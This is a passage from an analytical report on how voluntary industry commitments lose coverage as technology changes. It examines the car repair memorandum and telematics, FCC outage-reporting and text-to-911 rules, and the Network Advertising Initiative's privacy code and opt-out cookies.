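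Remote diagnosis could have a similar effect. A dealer with direct access to a car's fault codes could tell the owner what was wrong before the owner left home, while an independent garage would need to see the car first. The agreement might not help the garage, because its mechanic could still get the codes through the port once the car arrived. Some repairs may no longer need a workshop, since manufacturers increasingly fix software faults with over-the-air updates. GAO notes that dealers would probably lose that work too.

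The complaint about enforcement is harder to test. The industry task force that now handles disputes gave GAO all 238 complaints it had received between December 2020 and June 2023, or about eight a month for the whole country. GAO found some that suggested a garage could not get what it needed, but its reviewers often could not tell what had gone wrong and did not try to count such cases. The low number could mean that problems are rare, or that busy garages find it quicker to send the car to a dealer than to start a procedure that may end without a binding decision.

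Carmakers have a serious security argument for keeping control of access. Researchers have shown that a hacker could use a weakness in a telematics system to attack many vehicles at once, which is not a risk with a cable and a port. All eight carmakers had concerns about open access but said they could share data through their own closed systems, and two already did so to a limited extent. Two of the cybersecurity specialists GAO spoke to thought secure sharing with garages was possible. Security is therefore a good reason to check who connects but a weak reason to refuse garages altogether. It also doesn't settle who should do the checking. If the manufacturer does, it holds what Hart called the residual right of control, and garages depend on its terms.

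Independent garages' share of the market had not fallen by the early 2020s, as it should have if the gap were already hurting them badly. GAO calculated from trade figures that independents' repair revenue rose by about 43% between 2014 and 2022, compared with 45% for dealerships. Businesses other than dealers kept about 70% of the money Americans spent on their cars after purchase, although that total includes car washes and other things unrelated to repair. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Committee Advances Right to Repair Provisions*, the carmakers' association puts independents' share of repairs on out-of-warranty cars at 75%.

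These figures cannot rule out later harm. Many of the cars in garages in 2022 were years old and built to earlier designs. The newest cars, nearly all of which send data, tend to go to dealers anyway while under warranty, so a loss of business might show up only as those cars age.

In early 2024, the agreement still covered nearly all the information a mechanic needed once the car was in the garage, but very little of the new business of detecting faults remotely and bringing customers in. Whether this counts as decay depends on the agreement's purpose. It still worked well if the purpose was to let garages fix cars, but it had become less effective if the purpose was to let them compete with dealers on equal terms. The equal-access wording supports the second reading, although clause 2(e) suggests that the carmakers never agreed to extend equal access that far.

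### What the mechanics' surveys add

Later surveys, produced by people with a stake in the outcome, report worse results. In the latest, *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026), 88% of the mechanics surveyed said they had turned away repairs in the past year because they could not get, or could not afford, the software tools.

All three authors campaign for repair rights. Wiens runs iFixit, which sells repair tools and parts. Proctor works for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, and O'Reilly works for FULU, another advocacy organisation. They end with proposals for legislators, including capping software prices and giving owners control over wireless data.

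*Closing Shop* draws on a survey of independent shops across the country, a comparison of manufacturers' software prices and a reading of the contracts that mechanics have to accept. Its executive summary does not give the number of shops or explain how they were chosen. PIRG was promoting a survey on the subject in March 2026, when Ferraina (2026), who owns a tyre shop in Massachusetts, shared the link with other mechanics on an online forum in *Right to Repair Survey*. Ferraina had heard about it from a campaigner who came into the shop. If this was the survey behind *Closing Shop*, mechanics annoyed about software were probably more likely to answer, and the true national figure could be well below 88%.

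The question also treats a garage that turned away one car in a year the same as one that turned away fifty.

TechSpot's *Tech-packed cars are driving up repair bills and insurance costs* (2026) also sets out an estimate that software problems waste about $12 billion of mechanics' time a year. About one repair in five at an independent shop needs the manufacturer's software, and the median mechanic reported spending 75 minutes per job buying access, downloading, logging in and waiting. That comes to 83 million hours a year across the country, valued at $140 an hour. The estimate depends on mechanics' guesses about their own time. It also treats the median as an average, which could make the total too low if a few jobs take very long.

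When independent mechanics have trouble accessing repair software, they typically have the car in the garage and a laptop plugged into it, but the software needs another subscription or won't accept the login. Most of these problems don't involve telematics. Subscriptions are harder for a neighbourhood garage to afford because it might see five makes in a morning, while a dealer can spread the cost of one brand's software over every car it services.

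The memorandum already requires carmakers to sell their tools on fair and reasonable terms, and clause 2(e) does not exclude these problems from it, so they are not a loss of coverage caused by wireless data. A carmaker that charges an unreasonable price is breaking its promise, but if the price is reasonable under the text and still too high for a small garage, the promise was weak from the start.

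The original memorandum permits some of the locks. Since 2014, it has allowed carmakers to route anti-theft resets through a separate system. For example, the owner of a Ford pickup replaced a faulty brake module and bought Ford's software, which then asked for professional security credentials to reset the anti-theft system.

*Closing Shop* offers mostly examples as evidence on telematics. When a Lexus needs an oil change, the owner's phone shows a button for contacting a Lexus dealer. General Motors sends some maintenance alerts to a driver's preferred dealer if the driver has opted in. (GAO interviewed General Motors, which may have been one of the two carmakers that shared some data with dealers, or may not regard an alert as data.) One independent mechanic said that a garage with the same information could order parts as soon as the warning light came on, then call the customer. These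 examples support the worry about steering that independents described to GAO, but the 88% figure does not measure steering.

An earlier survey has the same limits. In Auto Care Association's *84% of Independent Repair Shops View Vehicle Data Access as Top Issue* (2024), 63% of shops had difficulty with routine repairs every day or every week, and 51% sent up to five vehicles a month to a dealer. The headline slightly overstates the finding, because the 84% are shops that rated data access as extremely or very important, not shops that named it as their main concern (Auto Care Association research memo, 2024). More shops gave that rating to data access than to any other issue.

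The surveys and GAO's interviews are broadly consistent. GAO also heard from nine independent repairers who could not get particular data, such as a technician whose third-party tool could not read a car's tyre pressure system. Garages clearly have trouble with modern cars, but the evidence so far suggests that the usual causes are prices, software locks and the limits of third-party tools, more than missing wireless data.

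### The federal bill

The repair groups have tried to close the telematics gap through the REPAIR Act, a bill in Congress. The February 2025 version would have required carmakers to give owners and their chosen garages vehicle-generated data in the same way, at the same time and at the same cost as they give it to dealers. For cars that transmit data wirelessly, this included wireless access.

On 21 May 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee replaced the earlier bill text with a narrower version. According to CollisionWeek's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Codifies Industry MOUs* (2026), the new version turns the 2014 and 2015 memoranda into law and lets the Federal Trade Commission enforce them, but leaves out the telematics mandate. Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* reports that the committee approved the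 wider vehicle bill containing this version by 48 votes to 1.

For ordinary cars, the bill would enact sections 1 to 5 of the memorandum's repair terms, according to SEMA News' *U.S. House Committee Advances Legislation to Enact Right-to-Repair Provisions*. If the bill copies those sections whole, the 2014 telematics exclusion in clause 2(e) will become federal law. A regulator could then act against carmakers that withhold manuals or tools from garages, which should improve compliance, but the coverage of wireless data would stay as narrow as before.

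| Text | Wireless repair data | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum, 2014 | Outside the text, unless dealers get it, the repair needs it and the port lacks it | Industry panel, not binding |
| Massachusetts law, 2020 | Owners and their chosen garages get direct access through an open platform | State law, under challenge in court |
| National commitment, 2023 | Carmakers share it if a repair needs it and garages cannot get it elsewhere | Industry panel, not binding |
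| Maine law, 2023 (amended 2026) | Similar to Massachusetts, with platforms due by September 2027 | State commission, under challenge in court |
| House committee bill, 2026 | No new duty to share it | Federal Trade Commission |

The agreement's text seems to have stayed the same more because updates were blocked than because they were slow. The gap has been public since 2014, and people have proposed specific ways to close it in two states and in Congress. Carmakers sued over both state laws, and the dealers' association, NADA, urges Congress to reject the full REPAIR Act and pass the committee's version. This opposition doesn't prove bad faith, since the security problem is real.

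Supporters of the full bill have not given up. The small-business lobby NFIB (2026) wrote to the House in June to object that the new text lacked key provisions. The bill's lead Senate sponsor, Ben Ray Luján, wants repair provisions in the next highway funding law, according to the Auto Care Association's *Federal Legislative Update* (2026). In late August, Bigelow and Wilson were unsure whether even the narrower bill would get enough support before the session ended.

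## What happened to telephone companies' voluntary commitments as networks changed?

The House bill on car repair would turn an industry agreement into law without closing the agreement's gap on wireless data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, also replaced voluntary schemes in the telephone industry with binding rules in 2004, 2014 and 2022. New technology contributed to the first two changes but apparently not to the third. In the first case, new technology had left a gap in an existing binding rule, which the FCC initially tried to fill with a voluntary scheme.

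### Reporting when the network fails

Since 1992, companies with wired telephone networks have had to tell the FCC about major breakdowns and their root causes. Engineers from across the industry studied the reports and wrote recommended practices, such as keeping duplicate power supplies physically apart. By 2004 they had written more than 700, all of which companies were free to ignore.

The 1992 rule left out mobile and satellite services, an omission that mattered more as mobile phones spread. During 2003, the number of wired lines fell from 187.5 million to 181.4 million while mobile subscriptions rose from 140.8 million to 158.8 million, according to the FCC's *New Part 4 of the Commission’s Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004). If each line and each subscription counts as one connection, the binding rule's coverage drifted down from about 57% of telephone connections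 to 53% that year, even though its text had not changed.

Starting in 1999, the FCC asked the industry, through an advisory council, to try voluntary outage reporting for the services its reporting rule did not cover. Fewer than three dozen companies enrolled. In the last phase of the trial, the organisers asked 28 companies to submit each month either an outage report or a statement that they had had no outages. On average, 17.5 of them (63%) did so. Participation rose to 82% in the third quarter of 2003, then fell to 69% in the fourth.

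The trial's response rate was 63%, and companies left critical fields blank in most of their reports. The organisers removed the companies' names before anyone analysed the reports, and companies didn't have to say whether an outage had affected mobile or satellite service. A group representing business customers concluded that nobody could learn anything definite about the networks' reliability from the data, and called the trial a failure.

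When the FCC proposed compulsory outage reporting for mobile, cable and satellite companies in 2004, most of the industry objected. AT&T wanted the existing reporting duty made voluntary too. Mobile carriers argued that competition already gave them a strong reason to prevent outages, and that a new body, the Industry-Led Outage Reporting Initiative, would give the FCC all the information it needed. CTIA, their trade association, said that less than 5% of the recommended practices came from compulsory reports. Several companies also raised security concerns, which carried weight so soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Outage reports show where a network is weak, and these companies believed the law would protect the reports from publication only if companies submitted them voluntarily.

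The FCC had received no reports from the new initiative. When an FCC employee tried to attend a meeting, the organisers asked them to leave. The FCC counted only 33 telecommunications companies in the initiative and two related committees, out of 4,748 that operated between states. That is less than 1%, though the count is a little unfair because it treats a tiny local firm the same as Verizon Wireless, which said it took part.

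The FCC knew of no recommended practices that had come out of the voluntary trials for mobile networks. Of the 729 practices that applied to mobile service, engineers had originally written 723 for wired networks.

The FCC was not a neutral judge of its own reporting system. But the Department of Homeland Security, which also wanted the data, said it would accept a voluntary scheme if every carrier made an "absolute commitment" to report fully and on time, and nobody could show that every carrier had made one.

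New York City and two associations of local governments attributed the trial's poor results to a free-rider problem. A company that reports an outage bears the cost and risks bad publicity, while everyone benefits from better information. Participation was patchy even though carriers had helped design the trial to keep their reports confidential.

The FCC adopted the compulsory rule in August 2004, five years after it first asked for voluntary reports and twelve years after the original rule. The new rule applied to outages that lasted at least thirty minutes and potentially affected at least 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 people losing service for half an hour. The FCC addressed the security objection by keeping all the reports confidential. *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps* (2004) concedes that compulsory reporting might not be the FCC's first choice but says that voluntary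 methods had not produced the information it needed.

The FCC wanted a voluntary trial because mobile phone use was growing. The trial already covered mobile networks, so their growth doesn't explain why it failed. Too few companies took part, and those that did sent in poor reports.

### Internet telephony and the broadband gap

The new rule did not cover data networks, although Homeland Security warned the FCC that people would make more of their calls over the internet. Between the end of 2008 and the end of 2010, subscriptions to internet telephone services rose by 46% and conventional lines fell by 17%, according to the FCC's *The Proposed Extension of Part 4 of the Commission’s Rules* (2012). The share of fixed lines covered by the rule therefore fell from about 87% to 79%. By the end of 2010, 31% of home lines used the internet.

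In May 2010, press reports said a server failure had disrupted AT&T's internet telephone service across 22 states, where it had about 1.15 million customers. The FCC learned of this from the press because AT&T had no duty to report it. Since 2005 the FCC had required internet telephone companies to connect emergency calls to 911, but it had no reliable way of knowing when those calls failed.

The industry again asked for a voluntary scheme, arguing that competition gave companies enough reason to prevent outages and that internet networks send traffic around a broken link. The FCC replied that the recent outages had happened anyway, and that without reports nobody could tell how often rerouting worked. In New York State, companies outside the traditional telephone network had promised to take part in voluntary reporting, and the state's utility regulator called the results "a disappointment".

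By then the FCC also had some evidence that compulsory reports led to repairs. In 2008 the number of wireline outages was growing by 3.5% a month. An industry committee traced most of the increase to damaged cables and recommended ways to prevent the damage. Over six months, the estimated number of lost 911 calls fell by more than 40%. The FCC had no comparison group, so part of the fall might have happened anyway. Still, only someone with every company's reports could see the increase, which is a good reason to require all of them to report.

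In February 2012, nearly eight years after the previous extension, the FCC applied the outage-reporting duty to "interconnected" internet telephony, meaning services whose users can exchange calls with ordinary telephone numbers. An app that connects only its own users is not covered. The internet telephony companies had 24 hours to notify the FCC of most outages, or four hours if a 911 call centre might be affected, compared with two hours for conventional services. The FCC began accepting their reports on 17 December (Lightwave, *VoIP Outage Rules Start Dec. 17*, 2012).

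The FCC had proposed a much broader rule that would also have covered calls too poor in quality to use and failures of broadband itself, but it put off both parts. It tried again in 2016 because its requirements were still "largely centered on legacy networks", according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Improves And Proposes Updates To Its Communications Network Outage Reporting Requirements*. One FCC commissioner called the proposal a "power grab over the Internet" and said the agency lacked the legal authority for it. The FCC's *Amendments to Resilient Networks Disruptions to Communications* (2024) proposed broadband reporting again, alongside a separate plan to classify broadband as a telecommunications service.

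The FCC's order *Resilient Networks*, adopted in May 2026, did not require ordinary broadband providers to report outages. Officials have known about this gap since at least 2004, so slowness alone can't explain it. The dispute over legal authority has probably mattered more. That dispute is substantive, because a regulator can't extend a rule to companies that Congress hasn't put under its control.

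Rules that sort companies by technology can also confuse the companies they cover. By 2026, cable companies often seemed unsure whether a failed telephone service counted as "cable telephony" or internet telephony, and they reported the same kind of outage in different ways. The difference hardly mattered to emergency managers, so the FCC merged the two categories on its disaster reporting form. It kept the ordinary outage-reporting requirement for companies that resell service on another company's network, despite a request to exempt them, because resellers often know which of their customers have lost service when the network's owner does not.

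### Texting 911

People who are deaf, or who are hiding from an intruder, may need to text 911 instead of calling. The four nationwide mobile carriers voluntarily promised to support these texts. The FCC adopted a binding rule in August 2014, which came "on the heels of" that promise, according to Kelley Drye's *FCC Adopts Text-to-911 Rules for Wireless Carriers and Certain OTT Texting Apps*. In September 2011, the FCC had first asked for comments on how to bring texting to 911.

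The four carriers' promise left out customers of smaller carriers, for reasons unrelated to technology. It also left out people who sent messages through internet apps, because a carrier can deliver texts sent through its own service but can't make a promise on behalf of another company's app. The four carriers could fairly argue that they had agreed to act without a rule, but that didn't help people whose messages never passed through their texting systems.

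Early in 2014 the FCC proposed that all text providers should support 911 by the end of the year, and asked whether app companies were technically able to do it. The final rule applied to every mobile carrier and to "interconnected" texting apps, which can exchange messages with ordinary phone numbers, but not to apps that "only support communications among users of games or social media", as RCR Wireless' *Policy* reported. The rule could therefore cover one messaging app and leave out another that looked the same to its users.

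There is a technical reason for limiting the rule to apps that can reach phone numbers: they already have a route into the telephone network, where 911 call centres are. But the FCC again defined a new service by its connection to the old network, as it had with internet telephony. If people move to apps without that connection, the rule will cover fewer of their messages.

It is less clear how much this gap matters in an emergency. Someone who spends all day on a gaming app can usually send ordinary texts from the same phone. The gap is more serious for someone with a tablet and no mobile plan, or for anyone who doesn't realise in time that the app can't reach 911.

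Emergency call centres were probably a bigger obstacle than apps in 2014. When the FCC adopted its text-to-911 rule, just over 100 of them, in parts of 16 states, could accept texts. Companies had to be technically ready by 31 December 2014 and to start delivering texts by 30 June 2015 or six months after a call centre asked for the service, whichever was later. If the local call centre never asked, a text to 911 would still fail whichever company carried it, though companies already had to send an automatic reply telling the sender.

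Three of the five commissioners dissented from at least part of the order, according to the FCC's *Facilitating the Deployment of Text-to-911 and Other Next Generation 911 Applications* (2014). The FCC also left several questions for later, including how to send the texter's exact location, how text-to-911 should work for people roaming on another network, and how to handle future kinds of texting. In June 2026 it adopted reliability rules for the internet-based networks that now carry 911 calls and asked for comments on how call centres could take video calls (FCC, 2026).

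The texting commitment is a better example of decay through technological change than the outage trial, because the carriers' promise could not cover messages sent through other companies' apps. But the FCC acted so soon that the promise had little time to become outdated. Apps already existed when the carriers made it, so some of the gap in coverage was there from the start.

### Sharing networks after a disaster

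In 2016 a group of mobile carriers agreed that if a disaster knocked out one carrier's network, its customers could use the others' working networks where this was reasonable and technically feasible. Under their Wireless Network Resiliency Cooperative Framework, the carriers also promised to help one another during emergencies, work with local governments, help consumers prepare and keep the public informed. The FCC endorsed the agreement instead of writing rules, according to Converge Digest's *FCC begins mandatory disaster response*.

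Six years later the FCC made the five commitments compulsory. Under its *Disruptions to Communications* (2022), the duties applied to every mobile company with its own network, and more kinds of event would trigger them. Companies also had to test whether roaming between their networks worked and, after a disaster, report on how they had performed.

None of these changes was made because of a new technology. TV Technology's *FCC Sets Rules for Enhancing Wireless Networks During Disasters* links the order to Hurricane Ida, earthquakes in Puerto Rico, winter storms in Texas and wildfires in the West. The carriers had promised to share mobile networks, and in 2022 people still relied on those networks after a storm.

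One weakness was limited participation. The framework had seven signatories in 2022, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Makes Wireless Network Resiliency Cooperation Mandatory* (2022), but one was CTIA, which has no network. The other six were carriers, including AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, so most mobile customers in the country were probably with a signatory. But sharing only works if the company whose tower still works has agreed to it, and in a rural area that may be a small carrier that never signed.

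The new tests and reports suggest that the other weakness was performance, or at least the FCC's inability to check it. A roaming agreement between two carriers is of little use in a storm if their engineers haven't tested it beforehand.

The wider triggers are harder to classify. The original triggers may have been too narrow from the start. But in 2024 the FCC argued that disasters had become more frequent and severe. If so, conditions changed after the framework was written, even though the technology did not.

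The FCC considered requests to change the rule in 2023 and described the same five duties in the resulting order. In a 2024 notice, the FCC estimated that the paperwork would take the whole industry 4,575 hours a year, which is a modest burden for companies of this size. The rule applies only to mobile companies with their own networks.

A related scheme shows that participation can stay low even when nothing technical prevents it. Since 2007 the FCC has run an initially voluntary system in which communications companies report daily on the state of their networks during a major disaster. In 2011 the industry cited it as the model for internet telephony. The FCC made it compulsory for wired, mobile, cable and internet telephone companies in a 2024 order that took effect in February 2025.

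Broadcasters could still choose whether to report, and in most disasters the FCC received information on only 20% to 35% of their stations. No satellite company had ever filed a report. In 2024 the FCC cited advances in technology, new public alert systems and worse disasters as reasons to reconsider the voluntary approach for broadcasters. But its main complaint was that voluntary reports left gaps in what emergency officials knew.

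Regulators can also cut back binding rules. In May 2026 the FCC dropped the final report that companies had to file when a disaster ended, because their estimates of when service would return were so often wrong. It also exempted companies that don't own or operate networks in the affected area, since the networks' owners already report on the same equipment. According to tlp.law's *FCC Publishes Report and Order to Modernize DIRS in Federal Register* (2026), both changes took effect on 30 June, but a new duty for the networks that emergency services use is on hold indefinitely.

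The same order made it voluntary for nearly all companies to report how many broadband users had lost service. The exceptions are companies that receive certain federal funds in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The FCC described broadband as "a critical lifeline" in a disaster, but it wanted engineers to spend their time restoring service instead of filling in forms, and no company had objected to the change.

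## What happened to online privacy codes as tracking methods changed?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had no practical way to write a binding rule for online privacy, as the Federal Communications Commission did for outage reporting when voluntary reporting disappointed it. The FTC asked Congress for a law on online profiling in 2000, but Congress did not pass one. American privacy codes therefore depended mostly on companies' willingness to join them and stay. In *Many Failures*, a history from the non-profit World Privacy Forum, Gellman and Dixon (2011) found that most of the industry's privacy self-regulatory bodies of 1997 to 2007 had disappeared.

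### The programmes that closed

Gellman and Dixon chose the eight programmes they considered the leading ones of the period. Industry ran five, the government was involved in two, and the eighth was a technical standard that companies, academics and consumer groups developed together. They worked from public documents and archived web pages, so they could have missed programmes that left no record.

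Three of the five industry programmes had closed by 2011. A fourth, the Online Privacy Alliance, still had a website but no substantial reported activity since 2001. The fifth, the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), had shrunk to two members and then revived.

Gellman and Dixon counted it as a failure whenever a self-regulatory body disappeared. That is a harsh test, because a voluntary programme might close for a good reason, such as being replaced by a law. They also looked at how much of the industry had joined, whether anyone outside the industry had a say, and whether audits took place. They noted that the standards quickly became outdated as technology changed, but gave more weight to companies losing interest once the threat of regulation had faded.

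The Individual Reference Services Group closed after about four years. Its fourteen members, including Equifax, Experian and LexisNexis, sold information that identifies or locates people. They announced the group at an FTC workshop in June 1997, and promised to limit who could get non-public information and to undergo annual reviews. The FTC recommended letting them try self-regulation, although their principles gave people no way to check the public records the companies held about them.

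The group shut down in September 2001. Its lawyer said the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, now regulated the information. Gellman and Dixon call this deceptive because the act had been law for almost two years and applies to financial institutions, which the group's members were not. The lawyer's statement was about the information rather than the companies, so it may have been partly true if some of the data came from banks. Neither the lawyer nor Gellman and Dixon blamed a change in technology for the shutdown.

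The Better Business Bureau's BBBOnline, a stricter programme, did not last either. It checked companies' privacy practices, handled complaints and published statistics on them. It had licensed 244 companies by 2000, a tiny share of those online, and stopped taking applications in 2007. Gellman and Dixon suspect that its requirements discouraged companies from joining.

### How an opt-out cookie works

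The NAI lasted longer than the others and revised its code several times, so it is better evidence of how changing technology affects a code. Its members were ad networks, which supply advertisements to many unrelated websites. They published their principles in July 2000 after long discussions with the FTC.

The principles let people refuse "online preference marketing", the use of their browsing history to choose ads for them. Members also promised not to use identifiable medical or financial data for this purpose, and not to attach a name to browsing records they had already collected unless the person agreed.

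A person who wanted to refuse had to get a special cookie. The process worked roughly like this:

1. Someone opens a shopping site that carries an ad network's ads, and the browser fetches an ad from the network's server.
2. If the browser has no cookie from that network, the server places one containing a unique number.
3. When the person visits other sites with the same network's ads, the browser sends the number back. The network adds each visit to the profile it keeps under that number.
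4. To opt out, the person goes to the NAI's website, which shows which members have placed cookies on the computer, and ticks the ones to refuse.
5. The website replaces those cookies with opt-out cookies.
6. From then on, the browser sends the opt-out cookie. The network still shows ads but stops adding to the profile.

The opt-out disappeared whenever someone deleted their cookies. The browser then looked new to every ad network, and each could place a new tracking cookie. *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007) cites a December 2006 finding by the research firm comScore that about 31% of American computer users cleared their cookies in a given month. If a random 31% did so every month, only about a third of opt-outs would last three months. In practice, the same people probably cleared their cookies repeatedly, so more opt-outs would have survived. But those people may also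 have been the ones who most wanted to avoid tracking.

The drafters knew from the start that people's opt-outs could be lost. Their principles, which a participant named Chris reposted to a web standards group's mailing list in 2012 (*tracking-ISSUE-178*), required each network to warn people that they might have to opt out again after deleting cookies or changing browsers or computers.

It also failed for more ordinary reasons. When Dixon tested the NAI's page in 2007, it failed more than half the time on some standard combinations of browser and operating system. The NAI told the FTC that people often asked for help with the tool and that its staff solved most of their problems.

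Browser changes later made the tool even less useful. Firefox and Safari began to block cookies from third parties such as ad networks, which also blocked the industry's opt-out cookies, according to MediaPost's *DAA Revamps Behavioral Targeting Opt-Out Mechanism*. Since these browsers now blocked ordinary tracking cookies, their users needed the opt-out mainly for other kinds of tracking, which a cookie was poorly suited to stop.

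### Tracking without cookies

By 2007 companies could recognise a browser in several other ways. Adobe's Flash program, which played most online video, could store an identifier in its own folder, so deleting ordinary cookies did not remove it. A website could also hide an identifier in the browser's cache, the files a browser saves so that pages load faster.

One NAI member, Tacoda, used the cache to make its opt-out last longer. If a person opted out and later deleted their cookies, Tacoda's servers could recognise the identifier in the cache and restore the opt-out cookie. Dixon objected that other companies could use the same method to restore tracking cookies that people had deleted on purpose.

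Dixon concluded that the NAI agreement did not cover these methods, so a member could track people with them and still comply, but the agreement's text is less clear. The principles defined preference marketing as the use of data collected "over time and across Web pages" to predict what a person would like, without mentioning cookies. On a plain reading, a member that built profiles with Flash identifiers still had to give people a way to refuse. But the NAI's opt-out tool only set ordinary cookies, which shows that a code can still cover a new tracking method on paper when its opt-out tool no longer works.

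Dixon didn't know whether any NAI member used Flash to track people, so the report shows that members could have avoided the opt-out but not how many did. Not all the methods were new, since a programmer had described cache tracking in March 2000, four months before the NAI published its principles.

The wording was a bigger obstacle on phones, because the principles applied only to choosing ads "on the Web", and an ad inside a phone app is not on a web page. In April 2007, 24/7 Real Media, a full member of the NAI, launched an ad network for mobile phones. It was entering a business that its promise covered, at best, only partly, much as carmakers did when they added telematics.

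An opt-out cookie also applied to only one browser on one machine, so someone with a laptop and a phone had to opt out on both. A 2005 patent application described a way to reconnect people with their profiles even after they had deleted their cookies or switched computers.

Other companies tracked people without placing anything on their devices. The digital rights group CDT (2008) warned that new ad networks appeared to be using traffic data from internet service providers, and that no regulation or industry code addressed the practice.

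### Who belonged to the NAI

The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) estimated that the NAI's members had over 90% of the network advertising business, by revenue and by ads served. A majority of the commissioners still wanted a law, because the code could not bind new entrants or companies that dropped out. They recommended that the law be "technologically neutral" so that it would not go out of date. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, arguing that nobody had shown that the remaining 10% were causing a problem.

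Companies soon began to drop out of the NAI, which had twelve members in November 2000, five a year later and two, DoubleClick and Avenue A, the year after that. Some firms had closed or merged after the dot-com crash. But 24/7 Media and L90 had moved into a new associate category, whose members did not have to follow the principles. In 2005 and 2006 associates outnumbered full members.

The number of members exaggerates the loss of coverage, since DoubleClick was one of the largest ad networks. Still, an industry consultant estimated in 2007 that at least 50 companies were selling behavioural targeting and only about ten of them were full NAI members. These counts are hard to convert into a market share comparable with the FTC's 90%.

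Membership recovered after the NAI revised its code in 2008. *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements*, a study from around 2011, reported 66 member companies. The NAI had 96 members when it announced new guidance in May 2015 (NAI 2015) and over 100 when it published its 2018 code. By the 2025 review cycle, membership had fallen to 74, according to the NAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which attributes most of the recent losses to mergers.

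| Date | Full members | State of the code |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 12 | Covers profiling on the web, with an opt-out cookie |
| November 2003 | 2 | Unchanged |
| May 2007 | 8 | Unchanged |
| Around 2011 | 66 | Revised once, in 2008 |
| May 2015 | 96 | Extended to mobile apps (2013) and, through guidance, to tracking without cookies (2015) |
| Late 2017 | Over 100 | Web and mobile rules merged for 2018 |
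| 2025 | 74 | Replaced by a general framework |

In its first years, the NAI lost most of its members. The text of its code stayed the same, while online advertising was already moving beyond the methods its drafters had in mind. The departures probably caused most of the early loss of coverage, because they happened before phone advertising or Flash tracking became widespread.

Compliance is harder to judge. The NAI hired TRUSTe, a privacy certification company, to handle complaints, but TRUSTe published less about them over time and published nothing from September 2006 on. In 2005 TRUSTe was also an associate member of the NAI, which it was supposed to monitor. Dixon found no public sign that anyone had carried out the audits the principles required.

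### How long the updates took

The NAI left its principles unchanged for eight years. It then issued new versions in 2008, 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2020, according to the history in its *Code of Conduct*. Versions before 2013 had focused on ad networks. The 2013 version also covered ad exchanges and the platforms that buy and sell advertising space, as *NAI Releases Updated Code of Conduct for Online Behavioral Advertising* (2013) reported.

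The delays were long, however. The NAI first published rules for mobile apps in 2013, about six years after one of its members started a mobile ad network. Its guidance on tracking without cookies came out in May 2015, seven and a half years after Dixon's report. Under a later version of that guidance, NAI staff were to begin enforcing it on 17 April 2017.

The 2018 code merged the web and mobile rules and referred to separate guidance on linking a person's devices. The 2020 code added data from televisions and offline sources. It also covered any use of previously collected data to target ads across websites and apps, in an attempt to "future-proof" the rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *NAI's 2020 Code of Conduct Expands Self-Regulation for Ad Tech Providers*. Like the 2000 definition, this wording describes what a company does with data without naming the technology, which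 is probably the best a drafter can do.

The NAI argued that self-regulation was "nimble and flexible" and could respond to new technology faster than legislation. It did respond faster than Congress, and by the time states began to pass comprehensive privacy laws in 2018, the NAI had extended its code to phones, exchanges and tracking without cookies. Until then, most people would realistically have had no rule at all without the code, even when it was outdated.

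The NAI said it had not moved faster because it needed practical experience with a new technology before it could write sensible rules, and because consulting members kept their support for the code. Both reasons are reasonable, but neither easily explains a delay of more than seven years in addressing methods that critics had described in detail. Member companies also helped draft the revisions, although the rules would restrict their own business.

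Updating the text did not always give people an equally good tool. The NAI designed a new opt-out page that was meant to work whatever technology a member used, and later added one for ads that companies target by email address. In 2025 its cookie-based page covered more than 50 members, but the email page covered only a little over 20 advertising platforms, according to MediaPost's *NAI To Shut Down Opt-Out Tools*. (Some members may not have used email addresses for advertising at all.)

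In July 2023 the Network Advertising Initiative stopped enforcing its code so it could write new rules to fit state privacy laws. The old code formally remained in place, unenforced, for another nineteen months, until February 2025.

The framework that replaced the NAI's privacy code requires members to disclose how they handle data, follow the law and have procedures for checking that they do. They have to offer an opt-out from targeted advertising only where a law requires one. The NAI's president, Leigh Freund, said the group "didn't want to be a 51st state law", according to MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead*.

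The NAI revised its code deliberately, and the change weakened it for people in some states. Nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws at the time, but some, including Tennessee's and Iowa's, did not appear to let people refuse ads based on data that isn't linked to their identity. The old code had given everyone in the country that choice, though only with NAI members.

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) closed its opt-out pages in September 2025 and now directs people to tools from another industry group, the Digital Advertising Alliance. People can still opt out with many companies, but the NAI no longer requires its members to offer an opt-out.

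### Do Not Track

Engineers also tried to give people a way to refuse tracking whatever method a company used. An early attempt was the Platform for Privacy Preferences, the technical standard in Gellman and Dixon's history. Websites described their privacy practices in code that browsers could read, and the browser blocked cookies from sites whose practices the user disliked. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked more than 33,000 websites that used a short form of this code and found errors on about a third of them. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid code, which people had recommended for getting past cookie blocking in Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

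Do Not Track was a browser setting, so there was no opt-out cookie to lose. When someone turned it on, the browser added a short message to every request for a page, an image or an ad. The message therefore reached every company that received a request, including ad networks the person had never heard of. It applied equally to cookies, Flash identifiers and tracking methods invented later.

But a company could receive the signal and ignore it. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, set up a working group to define the signal and how companies should respond to it. The signal was fairly easy to define, but the group's members, who included browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates, could not agree on how companies should respond.

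Advertisers and privacy advocates disagreed about what "tracking" meant. Many advertisers thought that someone who sent the signal should stop seeing targeted ads, while privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting most of the data. The NAI's 2000 principles had matched the advertisers' view. After a person opted out, a network could no longer use browsing data for profiling, but it could still record the pages the person visited for "ad delivery and reporting".

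The working group's drafts listed permitted uses, such as security, for which companies could keep collecting data. In 2012 one participant proposed adding marketing, which would have let companies collect data for much the same purpose that people were trying to refuse. Chris replied, apparently with some sarcasm, that the NAI's principles were twelve years old and therefore "10 years more legitimate", and pasted in their full text.

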